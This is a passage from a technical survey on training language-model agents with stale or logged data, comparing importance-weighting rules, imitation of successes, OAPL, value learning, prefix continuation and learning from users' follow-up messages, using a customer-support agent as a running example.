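| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.000007 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.08 |

The first row is the most relevant to old conversations, because full weights tend to shrink as replies get longer. TOPR still applies the whole update from an old success, while VESPO applies almost none of it.

### Comparing the rules

Shen and colleagues tested several rules on a 30-billion-parameter model. They made 4 to 64 updates per batch, and more updates meant older data. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems:

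| Updates per batch | GRPO | GSPO | VESPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.0% | 59.9% | 70.0% |
| 8 | 57.0% | 59.1% | 70.0% |
| 16 | 51.1% | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| 32 | 52.4% | 50.0% | 64.5% |
| 64 | 48.6% | 47.6% | 61.8% |

At eight updates per batch, TOPR and CISPO each reached 48.7%, and Xi and colleagues' BAPO reached 63.6%. CISPO's training collapsed after about 280 steps. The TOPR run used length-normalized weights, which may have lowered its score. When Shen and colleagues added the same normalization to VESPO, training collapsed after about 350 steps as long replies came to dominate the updates. This result conflicts with the argument for GSPO's geometric mean, though GSPO may work well with few updates per batch, the setting its developers tuned it for.

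These rankings are not settled. On an 8-billion-parameter model, VESPO only tied with SAPO, another smooth rule. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports better results for its method, MinPRO, than for VESPO. MinPRO reduces the weight of later tokens using the smallest of the earlier ratios rather than the product of all of them. It remained effective at lags of up to 271 updates. The new method came out ahead in both papers, so a team would have to compare the rules on its own data.

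Limiting the importance weights may also not be enough. In *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026), the model that generated the data received new parameters only every 64 updates. At 8 and 32 billion parameters, CISPO and a plain weighted policy gradient started well but then lost much of their accuracy. Adding a penalty on the distance between successive policies kept training stable at all four model sizes.

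### Separating mismatch from lag

A token's total ratio can hide two different problems that partly cancel. Suppose the serving software gave a token a probability of 0.50 when the agent wrote it. The training software would have given it 0.40 with the same model weights, and the current model gives it 0.56. The software mismatch contributes a ratio of 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, and the change in the model since then contributes 0.56/0.40 = 1.4, so the total ratio is only 0.56/0.50 = 1.12.

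Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, write the split as

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{mismatch}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the serving software's probability, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the training software's probability for the same version of the model, and $\pi_\theta$ the current one. The two parts call for different limits. Mismatch is a numerical error, so it makes sense to mask a token if the ratio is far from 1 in either direction, whatever the advantage. Policy lag is partly the result of learning, so PPO's one-sided clipping suits it better. IcePop combines the two. In the example, a mask that accepts mismatches between 0.9 and 1.1 would remove the token, although its total ratio seems fine.

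#### Why the middle probability goes missing

The split requires $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which appears in both ratios. When generation and training alternate, the training software can calculate it before the first update. When they run at the same time, the model versions that generated an attempt may no longer exist when the attempt reaches the training software. Guan and colleagues call this the problem of missing old logits, where logits are the raw scores from which a model calculates probabilities.

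A common substitute is a blend of the serving software's old probability and the current one. Guan and colleagues prove that this adds no information, because both ratios then depend only on the total ratio. If the blend weights the two probabilities equally on a logarithmic scale, each ratio is the square root of the total. For the token above, both would be about 1.06, rather than the real values of 0.8 and 1.4. Limiting each ratio separately is then equivalent to choosing different limits for the total ratio.

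Using the current model's probability as the "old" one is worse because it can disable clipping entirely. *Probe the Harness* (2026) describes runs in which the training software recalculated the old probabilities at the start of each update and made one update per batch. Every ratio was then 1, so clipping never took effect in any of the 21 baseline runs with old data. Meanwhile, the recorded and current log probabilities came to differ by an average of 7 to 9 per token, which means the current model was typically more than a thousand times less likely to write each recorded token. The clipping statistics did not reflect this gap.

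#### Three ways to recover it

Guan and colleagues describe three exact solutions:

1. Save a snapshot of each version and reload it when its attempts reach the training software. In their tests, five snapshots took up 40 GB for a 4-billion-parameter model and 76 GB for a 30-billion-parameter one.
2. Keep a separate copy of the model that calculates old probabilities while the main one trains. Depending on how they divided the hardware, this made the training stage about 7% faster or 7% slower.
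3. Pause generation before each update, calculate the probabilities for the unfinished attempts with the version still in memory, then resume. This needs no stored versions, but it interrupts generation and requires the hardware to switch tasks.

The snapshot method was slow. The main comparison lists its extra time as 25 seconds for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one, while a more detailed breakdown lists totals of about 95 and 178 seconds per training step. Most of the time went into running old versions of the model over the recorded text.

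The faster alternative is a moving average of the model's weights that counts recent versions most. Guan and colleagues set its decay rate so that the average falls near the middle of the range of versions in the queue. They also reset it to the current model if fewer than 90% of tokens survive the masking and clipping. Without resets, the share of surviving tokens fell below 2% in one run, while two or three resets prevented this. The moving average took an extra 8 seconds for the smaller model and 34 for the larger one.

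They tested the methods on simulated service tasks, with data at most three versions old. These are the average success rates for the larger model:

| Source of the middle probability | Retail | Airline | Telecom | In-store | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whichever version is available | 65.4% | 57.0% | 44.8% | 18.3% | 25.9% |
| Blend of old and current | 65.8% | 53.5% | 44.0% | 31.5% | 20.7% |
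| Moving average | 67.8% | 60.0% | 45.0% | 33.4% | 28.5% |
| Exact, from snapshots | 69.7% | 59.0% | 45.0% | 34.6% | 30.7% |

The moving average achieved most of the gain from exact probabilities, though the differences on telecom tasks were negligible. Guan and colleagues warn that the moving average may become unreliable if the versions are very far apart.

A shop that updates its agent once a night can get the exact middle probability more easily. Before the update, it can use the training software to compute the probabilities of the day's conversations under the version of the agent that wrote them, and store the results. These remain available however long the shop keeps the conversations, and service to customers doesn't have to pause.

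### Whether training needs the correction at all

In PPO, the importance ratio multiplies each token's gradient and also determines whether to clip it. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed these functions one at a time while training a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, the number puzzle, with two updates per batch.

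Without the multiplication, GRPO and three of its variants, including GSPO, remained stable and learned almost as well. Without clipping, GRPO became unstable, but a variant that doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation remained stable for the full 300 steps, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its smaller updates. That variant's final reward was 0.73 without clipping, 0.71 without the multiplication and 0.74 with both. An objective with neither clipping nor the multiplication collapsed within about 180 steps.

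Removing the multiplication does introduce bias. For one token, the average update changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[(1-r_t)\,A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\right]$$

This is zero when the two models are identical and tends to grow as they diverge. With two updates per batch, most ratios are presumably close to 1, so there is little to correct.

Clipping never limits the update when the data are completely fresh, because every ratio is then 1. GRPO eventually collapsed in this setting too. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization (LGPO), which needs only the current model's probabilities. It leaves out any reply whose tokens have a geometric mean probability above about 0.86.

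The reason is that changing a probability $p$ by a small amount $\delta$ alters the policy by at least about

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Moving a probability by 0.01 has about 13 times as much effect at 0.98 as at 0.5. LGPO matched GRPO's accuracy on mathematics problems and cut the time for one pass through the data from 3.37 to 2.85 hours. With 16 updates per batch on Countdown, it finished with a reward of 0.76, compared with 0.66 for GRPO.

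These results are compatible with the evidence from longer lags. Zhang and colleagues expect LGPO to deteriorate when the data become old enough. Le Roux and colleagues found that the uncorrected policy gradient lost much of its accuracy as data aged, while PPO with clipping stopped improving. Huang and colleagues' VCPO remained stable at a lag of 128 updates, but it kept the importance weights and reduced the noise they caused. This shows that weights can work at long lags, but it doesn't show that every method needs them.

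### Using logs that are days old

A log's age in days and the number of updates are both poor guides to how much the model has changed, and therefore to which of these findings applies. Running the current model over the old conversations measures the change directly. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) uses the average absolute difference between the old and new log-probabilities of the recorded tokens.

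If that average is about 0.01, token probabilities have typically changed by about 1%. Whole-reply weights may then be usable even for conversations of around 1,000 tokens, and clipping without the multiplication may do little harm. At 0.1, the earlier calculations suggest that full weights would leave almost no effective data. The shop would then have to accept a bias, which would depend on the rule it chose. TOPR would draw the agent back towards the older version's successes, VESPO would ignore most of the log, and token-level masks would keep some words without correcting for how the conversation reached them.

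Li and colleagues note that discarding records by age alone removes more of the difficult problems, because they take longer to solve. Their method therefore gives less weight to the time spent generating an attempt if the model's probabilities for its text have barely changed. In mathematics training, it matched the accuracy of training on fresh data with 47.1% less GPU time. A shop's oldest records would include the refunds that customers complained about two weeks later, which are the only evidence of some mistakes.

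## Training on logged data without importance weights

Some methods use no importance weights instead of limiting them. The simplest one trains the model to copy the successful conversations in the log. Others calculate the policy the model should end up with, predict how well each reply will turn out, or let the current model take over an old conversation partway through.

### Copying the successes

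Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of recorded text, token by token. Filtered imitation removes the failures from the log and fine-tunes on the rest. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* that filtered imitation moves the weights in the same direction as a policy gradient if the current model generated the log and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

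With no baseline, the policy gradient estimated from $N$ trajectories is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i)=\frac{N_+}{N}\left[\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i:\,R_i=1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i)\right]$$

where $\log\pi_\theta(\tau)$ adds up the log-probabilities of the agent's own tokens and $N_+$ is the number of successes. The failures drop out because their reward is zero. The expression in brackets is the gradient for copying the successes, so the two methods differ only in the size of the step. Failed replies still become less likely, because the probabilities of all replies add up to 1.

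The result changes if an older model $\mu$ wrote a share $\lambda$ of the successes. Training then acts as if each success earned a reward proportional to

$$(1-\lambda)+\lambda\,c\,\frac{\mu(\tau)}{\pi_\theta(\tau)}$$

where $c$ is the current model's success rate divided by the older one's. The fraction is the importance weight turned upside down. It favours successes that the older model wrote often and the current model rarely writes, which pulls the current model back towards the older one.

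With enough training on one old log, the model approaches the older model's behaviour on the occasions when it succeeded. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives this limit as the old probability of each reply multiplied by its chance of positive feedback, rescaled to add up to 1. In the earlier example, investigating solves 22.5% of hard tickets, refusing solves 10%, and the current model investigates half the time. The effect of imitation depends on who wrote the log:

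| Older model's behaviour on 200 hard tickets | Solved by investigating | Solved by refusing | Investigations after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated 160 | 36 | 4 | 90% |
| Investigated 40 | 9 | 16 | 36% |

In both cases the trained model is better than the one that produced the log. In the second case, though, it is worse than the current model, because most of the recorded successes were refusals that worked by luck.

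*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) derives a weaker guarantee for old data. The importance weight $w$ of a logged response is the current model's probability of writing it divided by the old model's. Since any positive $w$ is at least $1+\log w$, training the current model to imitate old successes raises a lower bound on its average reward. The bound is exact when the two models assign the same probabilities, but it can be loose when they differ. If the current model is a hundred times less likely than the old one to write a success, $w$ is 0.01, and the bound replaces it with −3.6. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a method that tightens the bound by multiplying each example by a clipped importance weight, but this brings back the weights that imitation was meant to avoid.

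Filtered imitation suits live traffic because it needs only one attempt per ticket and no token probabilities, so a shop could use another vendor's transcripts. But it requires labels for which conversations succeeded, and most customers leave no rating. The successful conversations also skew toward easy tickets. If the agent solves 90% of easy tickets and 20% of hard ones, and both kinds are equally common, 82% of the training examples will be easy tickets.

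### What the failures contain

Corrêa and colleagues used Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks in which a program checks each plan, to test how much filtering helps. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 52 of 1,000 puzzles on average. After one round of training on its own successes, it solved about 110, compared with 71 after training on everything it had written. The model was tested on the same puzzles it had trained on, but it had seen correct solutions to only about 52 of them, so it did more than memorize.

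Dropping failures also avoids the runaway updates that Le Roux and colleagues warn about, but it removes some tasks from the data. If the agent failed all thirty tickets about damaged gifts, filtered imitation learns nothing from them, although the agent may have handled most steps correctly. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, in a manual check of 20 programming trajectories, at most 24% of the steps in failed attempts were mistakes. Its method uses a second language model to mark which steps are worth copying.

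*AREX-2* (2026) keeps mistakes in the prompt but trains only on the later decisions that make progress, such as diagnosing a fault or changing strategy, so the model learns to recover from errors without learning to make them. These examples come from attempts that eventually met the task's requirements, so the method can make use of failed steps within a successful ticket but not of tickets that failed overall.

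A failed attempt may also be a correct solution to a different task. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) rewrites the instruction to match what the agent achieved. The kettle attempt in which the agent refunded the whole order would become an example of handling a customer who wanted to return everything. On web navigation and tool-use tests, this improved results by 7.6% to 11.4% over copying successes alone, and relabelling 3,000 trajectories cost $2.98. The task in those tests is an instruction given at the start, but for a customer conversation the trainer would also have to rewrite every later message that mentions only the kettle.

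*AgentBrew* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs no success labels. It infers an instruction from the outcome of each raw trajectory, then credits each action by how much information it carries about that instruction. The method identifies what an agent did and which actions contributed to it, but not whether the customer wanted it.

Simply labelling failures seems to help less. In a robot experiment, *LEAF* (2026) added "Outcome: success" or "Outcome: failure" to the instructions during training and always used "Outcome: success" afterwards. The robots learned little from the failures, which took up training steps that would otherwise have gone to successful examples.

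### OAPL: calculating where the model should end up

A policy gradient uses data to decide which way to move the current model. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, instead use old data to calculate a destination. Their method, Optimal Advantage-based Policy Optimization with Lagged Inference policy (OAPL), starts from an objective that rewards good responses and penalizes distance from the behaviour policy $\mu$:

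$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. This objective has a known solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\mu(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-V^*(x))/\beta},\qquad V^*(x)=\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right]$$

OAPL estimates $V^*$ from a group of old attempts at the same prompt. It then takes the logarithm of the solution and trains the model to satisfy it by minimizing a squared error:

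$$\sum_i\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\mu(y_i\mid x)}-\left(r_i-\hat V^*(x)\right)\right)^2$$

One of the four kettle attempts succeeded, so with $\beta=1$, $\hat V^*$ is $\ln((e+3)/4)\approx0.36$. The successful reply should become $e^{0.64}\approx1.9$ times as likely as under the old model, and each failed reply about 0.7 times as likely. If the old model succeeded a quarter of the time, the new one would succeed 47.5% of the time.

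The solution holds for each response separately, so training on it requires no importance weight. An importance weight corrects how often each response appears in an average, but a response's target doesn't depend on how often it appears. The current model's probability still enters the formula as the quantity to be fitted. A weight of 21,000 would multiply an attempt's influence by 21,000, while the logarithm of that weight is only about 10.

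The gradient shows how OAPL limits its own updates. Each attempt pushes the model in proportion to

$$\left(r_i-\hat V^*\right)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\mu(y_i\mid x)}$$

At first the models are identical, so the logarithm is zero and the update is a policy gradient with $\hat V^*$ as the baseline. The update weakens as the model approaches the target and reverses if the model overshoots. Unlike the uncorrected policy gradient, training therefore stops lowering the probability of an old failure once the model reaches the target.

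#### Results with old data

Ritter and colleagues first used OAPL to train a 4-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, refreshing the model that generated the data every 50 updates. The trained model was more accurate on three test sets than one trained with importance-weighted GRPO on data at most one update old. OAPL also kept the policy's entropy from collapsing, and training remained stable with 100 updates between refreshes.

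In their test with the oldest data, Ritter and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter programming model. They generated eight answers per problem, removed the problems for which none was correct, and trained for roughly 400 updates before generating a second set. The paper's summary gives the longest lag as more than 400 updates. The trained model matched or slightly exceeded DeepCoder, which other researchers had trained from the same starting point with a version of GRPO. It used about 200,000 generated answers instead of 650,000. However, Ritter and colleagues reported the best of four saved versions and could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6%. Other methods have remained stable at lags of 128 to 271 updates, so the reduction in generated answers is more distinctive than the long lag.

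In *KARL* (2026), Databricks applied OAPL to agents that search document collections. The company generated eight attempts at each synthetic question and dropped the questions that the agent always or never answered correctly. After three rounds, the score on biomedical report writing had risen from 66.0 to 85.0.

The same project trained agents to summarize their own long histories, whereas *ClawGym II* excludes such summaries from training. Each summary received the same reward as the whole attempt. When the developers used a trained model to write summaries for an untrained search agent, the agent's score rose from 0.44 to 0.54. A reward this crude can therefore teach a model to write useful summaries.

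#### Why one attempt is not enough

All these experiments used automatically graded tasks, with a group of attempts at each. With a single attempt, $\hat V^*$ equals its reward, so the target is zero whether the attempt succeeded or failed. The best fit is then the old model, and training on each live ticket would undo whatever the current model had learned since then. A second model could predict $V^*$ instead. Ritter and colleagues mention earlier methods that do this but avoid it themselves because of the extra computation.

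OAPL treats the reward as a fixed property of the response, so customers' unpredictability causes another problem. Suppose every reply to a ticket has a 50% chance of success. The correct $V^*$ is 0.5, but with $\beta=1$ the formula gives about 0.62, even with many attempts. The average advantage is then −0.12, and training discourages every recorded reply, although none is worse than the others. An accurate predictor of each reply's average reward could correct this.

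OAPL also relies on the recorded model version and token probabilities. Ritter and colleagues empty their data store at every refresh so that all the data comes from one model version.

### Recovering a training run from its archive

Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, tested how much of a training run can be recovered from the attempts it generated. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for 1,000 updates with MaxRL, an algorithm that resembles GRPO but divides the advantage by the mean reward. They saved every batch, each containing 16 attempts at each of 256 mathematics problems. They then returned to the original model and tried to repeat its training without generating new attempts.

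Replaying the same updates on the same data failed. Accuracy on a mathematics test fell to nearly zero within 100 updates, and truncated token weights only delayed a sharp drop until about update 600. Sheng and colleagues trace this to the baseline. Small numerical differences make the replayed model drift from the one that wrote the data, after which the baseline no longer cancels out. For a given prompt, the expected update then increases

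$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+\,\|\,\hat\pi)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the replayed model, $\pi$ the model that wrote the batch, and $\pi^+$ that model's successful responses. The first term pulls the replayed model towards the successes. The second pushes it away from everything its predecessor wrote, so a small gap between the models can grow with each update.

Plain imitation reverses that push. Sheng and colleagues trained the original model to copy every archived response, right or wrong, with one update per batch in the original order. It followed the original learning curve closely. On four tests, the average gap was between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points. Copying only the last batch, repeatedly, worked almost as well:

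| Test | Gap before replay | Last batch only | Whole archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9 points | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 4.2 points | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 71.9 points | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The figures are differences from the original run's final model, averaged over tests that allowed between 1 and 32 attempts. A smaller model on school mathematics needed the last 50 batches to come within 0.9 points.

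Copying wrong answers did much worse than filtering in Blocksworld because the data came from the untrained model, and only the filter distinguished good behaviour from bad. It works here because reinforcement learning had already improved the models that wrote the archive's later batches, so copying them passed on the improvement. An experiment by Sheng and colleagues confirms this. When they replayed the batches backwards, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 57% to 70% within 100 updates, then fell back to 57% as the model copied earlier and earlier versions.

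Live traffic could meet the technical requirements, since this method needs neither rewards nor several attempts per ticket. But a shop could expect, at best, an agent about as good as the one that handled its latest tickets, which it already has. If the latest version is worse than an earlier one, the method copies the worse version. The experiments also used small models and automatically graded tasks, with no customers to influence what happened next.

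The more practical use of the archive is to train a different model. On two mathematics tests, an untrained model with 0.6 billion parameters did about as well after learning from the larger model's archive as after learning from fresh samples of the final model. A shop could likewise use its best agent's transcripts to train a cheaper replacement.

### Predicting the value of each reply

Value learning uses a log to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the average reward to expect after giving reply $a$ in situation $s$. Its classic form, Q-learning, adjusts each prediction towards the immediate reward plus the value of the best next reply:

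$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Because the formula assumes the best continuation instead of the one the old agent chose, the log can come from any agent, and the trainer doesn't need that agent's probabilities. Each ticket needs only one attempt. These requirements fit live traffic better than OAPL's do.

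Taking the maximum over predicted values favors replies whose values are overestimated. Suppose five replies are possible, each with a true value of 0.5, but the log shows only two of them. The predictions for those two are accurate, while each of the other three is equally likely to be 0.3 too high or too low. Seven times in eight, at least one unseen reply has a prediction of 0.8, so the maximum is 0.8 instead of 0.5. The formula then passes this error back to earlier steps. An agent that could talk to customers would try the overestimated reply and discover the mistake, but a fixed log has no data on that reply to correct the prediction.

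One solution is to avoid the maximum. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that first fits $Q$ to the rewards that actually followed each reply, then raises the probability of replies with high predicted values. This $Q$ predicts the reward if the old agent continues the conversation, so it undervalues a good question that the old agent usually followed with a bad refund. The second step can still favour an unseen reply whose value $Q$ overestimates.

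*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes two standard remedies. Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty that lowers the predicted value of actions outside the log. Implicit Q-learning, which Kostrikov and colleagues introduced in 2021, never evaluates unseen actions while it learns values. It estimates the value of a situation, $V$, by minimizing a lopsided squared error over the logged replies:

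$$\left|\tau-\mathbf{1}(d<0)\right|d^2,\qquad d=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(d<0)$ is 1 if $d$ is negative and 0 otherwise. With $\tau=0.5$, $V$ is the ordinary average, so if the log contains two equally common replies worth 0.2 and 0.8, $V$ is 0.5. With $\tau=0.9$, the loss weights underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates, and $V$ rises to 0.74, close to the value of the better reply. The method thus approximates the value of the best reply in the log without estimating the values of replies outside it.

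Neither remedy provides evidence about actions that are missing from the logs. If the old kettle agent never asked for a photo, conservative Q-learning will assign low values to photo requests, and implicit Q-learning will leave them out of its value estimates.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) adapts these ideas to language-model agents by applying implicit Q-learning to whole messages instead of single tokens, so predictions pass through a handful of steps rather than thousands. But Yang and colleagues describe value-based training of language models as largely unexplored, and there is little evidence yet that it can compete with policy gradients.

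A more cautious option is to leave the agent unchanged and use the predictions to choose between its drafts. *KARL* trained a small value model on its search agent's attempts. At each step, the agent wrote two candidates and continued with the one that had the higher predicted chance of success. Combining the results of 17 such searches raised its score from 59.6 to 70.4, though part of the gain came from running so many searches. A shop can't run 17 conversations with one customer, but its agent could draft two replies and send the one with the better prediction. Choosing between replies the agent would plausibly have written is less likely to favor a badly overestimated reply than searching through every possible reply.

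### Continuing from a logged beginning

Logged solutions can also serve as starting points for new attempts. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied problems that a model almost never solved in 512 attempts. GRPO learns nothing from such problems. The paper's method, PrefixRL, takes the beginning of an old correct solution and has the current model finish it several times. It trains the model only on the new tokens, which are on-policy, so it needs no importance weights, however old the beginning is.

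Success rates often jumped once the copied part included the key idea of a solution. Training on completions also improved performance on the original problems, even in runs that never trained the model to solve those problems from the beginning. Setlur and colleagues prove that a policy optimal for the combined set of full and partly solved problems is also optimal for the full problems alone. The proof assumes that the copied parts come from correct solutions that the model could learn to write itself.

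PrefixRL reached the same training reward as copying the old solutions and then using ordinary reinforcement learning, but in half the computing time, even counting the computation used to find the solutions. It also worked when the beginnings of the solutions came from a different family of models. Copying had reduced the variety of the model's answers, and the model's chance of solving a problem within 64 attempts fell after about 100 further updates.

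These problems had checkable answers and were text-only, so the model could return to any point by rereading the text. For the kettle ticket, the trainer would also need to restore a sandbox to that point. This works if the point comes after the customer has confirmed that the money should go back to the card, because a program can then check each attempted refund. If the copied part ended before the agent's question, the rest would depend on how the customer would answer each new version of the question.

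Tan and colleagues extend the idea to tasks that only a user can judge. They found that a model learning from one attempt per task often left better approaches untried. Their method runs extra attempts from saved copies of the workspace, and the model grades these itself, using the user's verdict on the original attempt as a reference. They also analyse when the benefit of the extra attempts outweighs the errors in those grades. The method suits office reports better than customer conversations, because the user's verdict on one draft of a report is a good guide to the quality of another.

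## Learning from the user's next message

Customers who dislike a reply often explain what was wrong with it. A reward of 0 discards that explanation, although a language model can usually understand it and improve its answer within the same conversation. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) turns this ability into a training method. The method adds the customer's reaction to the model's prompt and measures how it changes the probability of each token the model has already written. It requires only one answer and one reaction, without a grade or a second attempt.

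### Rescoring an answer with the reply in view

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects: "I said YES or NO only." The training software then runs the same model over the same answer twice. The first prompt contains only the original request. The second also contains the objection and asks the model to use it as guidance. The advantage of each token is the change in its log-probability:

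$$A_i=\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid h_i,o)-\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid h_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the token, $h_i$ is all the text before it (the conversation and the answer so far), and $o$ is the user's reply. With invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

| Token | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 80% | 84% | +0.05 |
| comma | 60% | 3% | −3.00 |
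| water | 50% | 40% | −0.22 |
| is | 90% | 88% | −0.02 |
| wet | 95% | 95% | 0 |

Most of the penalty falls on the comma, where the model went on instead of stopping. The words after it, "water is wet", get little penalty because they are a natural continuation with or without the objection. GRPO would have given every token of a failed answer the same negative advantage, including the correct YES.

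The advantages then go into the ordinary policy gradient. On average, this gives the same update as self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate its own behaviour when it has extra information. Self-distillation minimizes

$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_i)\,\|\,\bar\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_i,o)\right)$$

The bar means that training treats the probabilities computed with the reply as a fixed target. The model therefore learns to answer as if it already knew about the objection, instead of learning to ignore it.

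Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical justification. If the model treated the reply as evidence in the way Bayes' rule prescribes, the advantage of a whole answer would be

$$\log\frac{p(o\mid x,y)}{p(o\mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the conversation before the answer and $y$ is the answer. This measures how much likelier the reply is after this answer than in general. Under an idealized model of how users choose their messages, maximizing this also maximizes the user's satisfaction. But the argument fits complaints poorly. "I said YES or NO only" is much likelier after a wordy answer than after a plain YES, so Bayes' rule applied to real users' behaviour would favour the wordy answer. In practice, the method gets the right sign because the prompt presents the reply as guidance and the model has learned to follow guidance.

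### Results on real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the method on WildFeedback, a selection of real ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection that favours those in which users complained or asked for changes. It has about 20,000 conversations, but around 6,000 ended after one answer, so there was no reply to learn from. The other 14,000 provided about 50,000 interactions, each consisting of the conversation so far, an answer and the user's next message.

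The table shows four models' scores before and after training. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers over reference answers, IFEval checks whether answers follow instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge. ArenaHard also uses a judge model and has separate scores for creative writing and for difficult mathematics and programming requests.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, maths and code | ArenaHard, writing | MMLU-Pro |
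|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Qwen3-4B's score on mathematics and programming fell from 9.0 to 7.8, the only clear regression. The same model had the largest gain, on AlpacaEval. Most of the Olmo models' gains are small, and some may be due to chance, since the table has no margins of error.

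Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the logged answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the improvement did not come from copying them. Many of the answers came from models weaker than Qwen3-4B, and users expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

The choice of conversations mattered too. When trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval instead of 2.6, and its mathematics and programming score fell by 0.6. A shop could similarly select conversations with complaints, but it would learn nothing from customers who leave without replying. The last answer in every conversation also has no reply, and a support agent's last answer is often the one that confirms the refund.

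### Why the training objective is biased

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers in WildChat. The dataset does not include their token probabilities, so Kleine Buening and colleagues could not calculate importance weights. They minimized the same self-distillation loss over the recorded answers and acknowledge that this objective is biased.

At each position, the loss correctly compares the current model's probabilities with and without the reply. The bias arises because the positions come from GPT's answers. Suppose the current model already answers 95% of YES-or-NO questions with a single word. It would rarely write the unwanted comma itself, but the comma appears constantly in a log full of wordy GPT answers. Training then concentrates on GPT's mistakes and misses those that only the current model makes.

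Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, give an upper limit on the resulting error in the gradient:

$$2G\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\nu_{\log},\nu_\theta)$$

Here $G$ is the largest gradient at any position, and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ measures how much the partial answers in the log differ from those the current model would write. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Two different models rarely write the same opening paragraph, so for long answers $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is probably close to 1, and the limit guarantees little.

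Estimating the loss from one token per position can introduce a second bias. The estimate is correct on average if the current model picks that token, but using the token GPT picked requires another importance ratio, which the trainer cannot compute from the log. A company that trains on its own agent's latest conversations largely avoids both problems.

### Scores and hints from every turn

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a personal assistant while people use it. A judge model reads each of the assistant's outputs and the user message or tool result that follows, then scores the output +1, −1 or 0. There is only one attempt per prompt, so the score serves as the advantage, with no baseline subtracted. The assistant updates after every 16 samples, which keeps the data close to on-policy, so the missing baseline adds noise but little bias.

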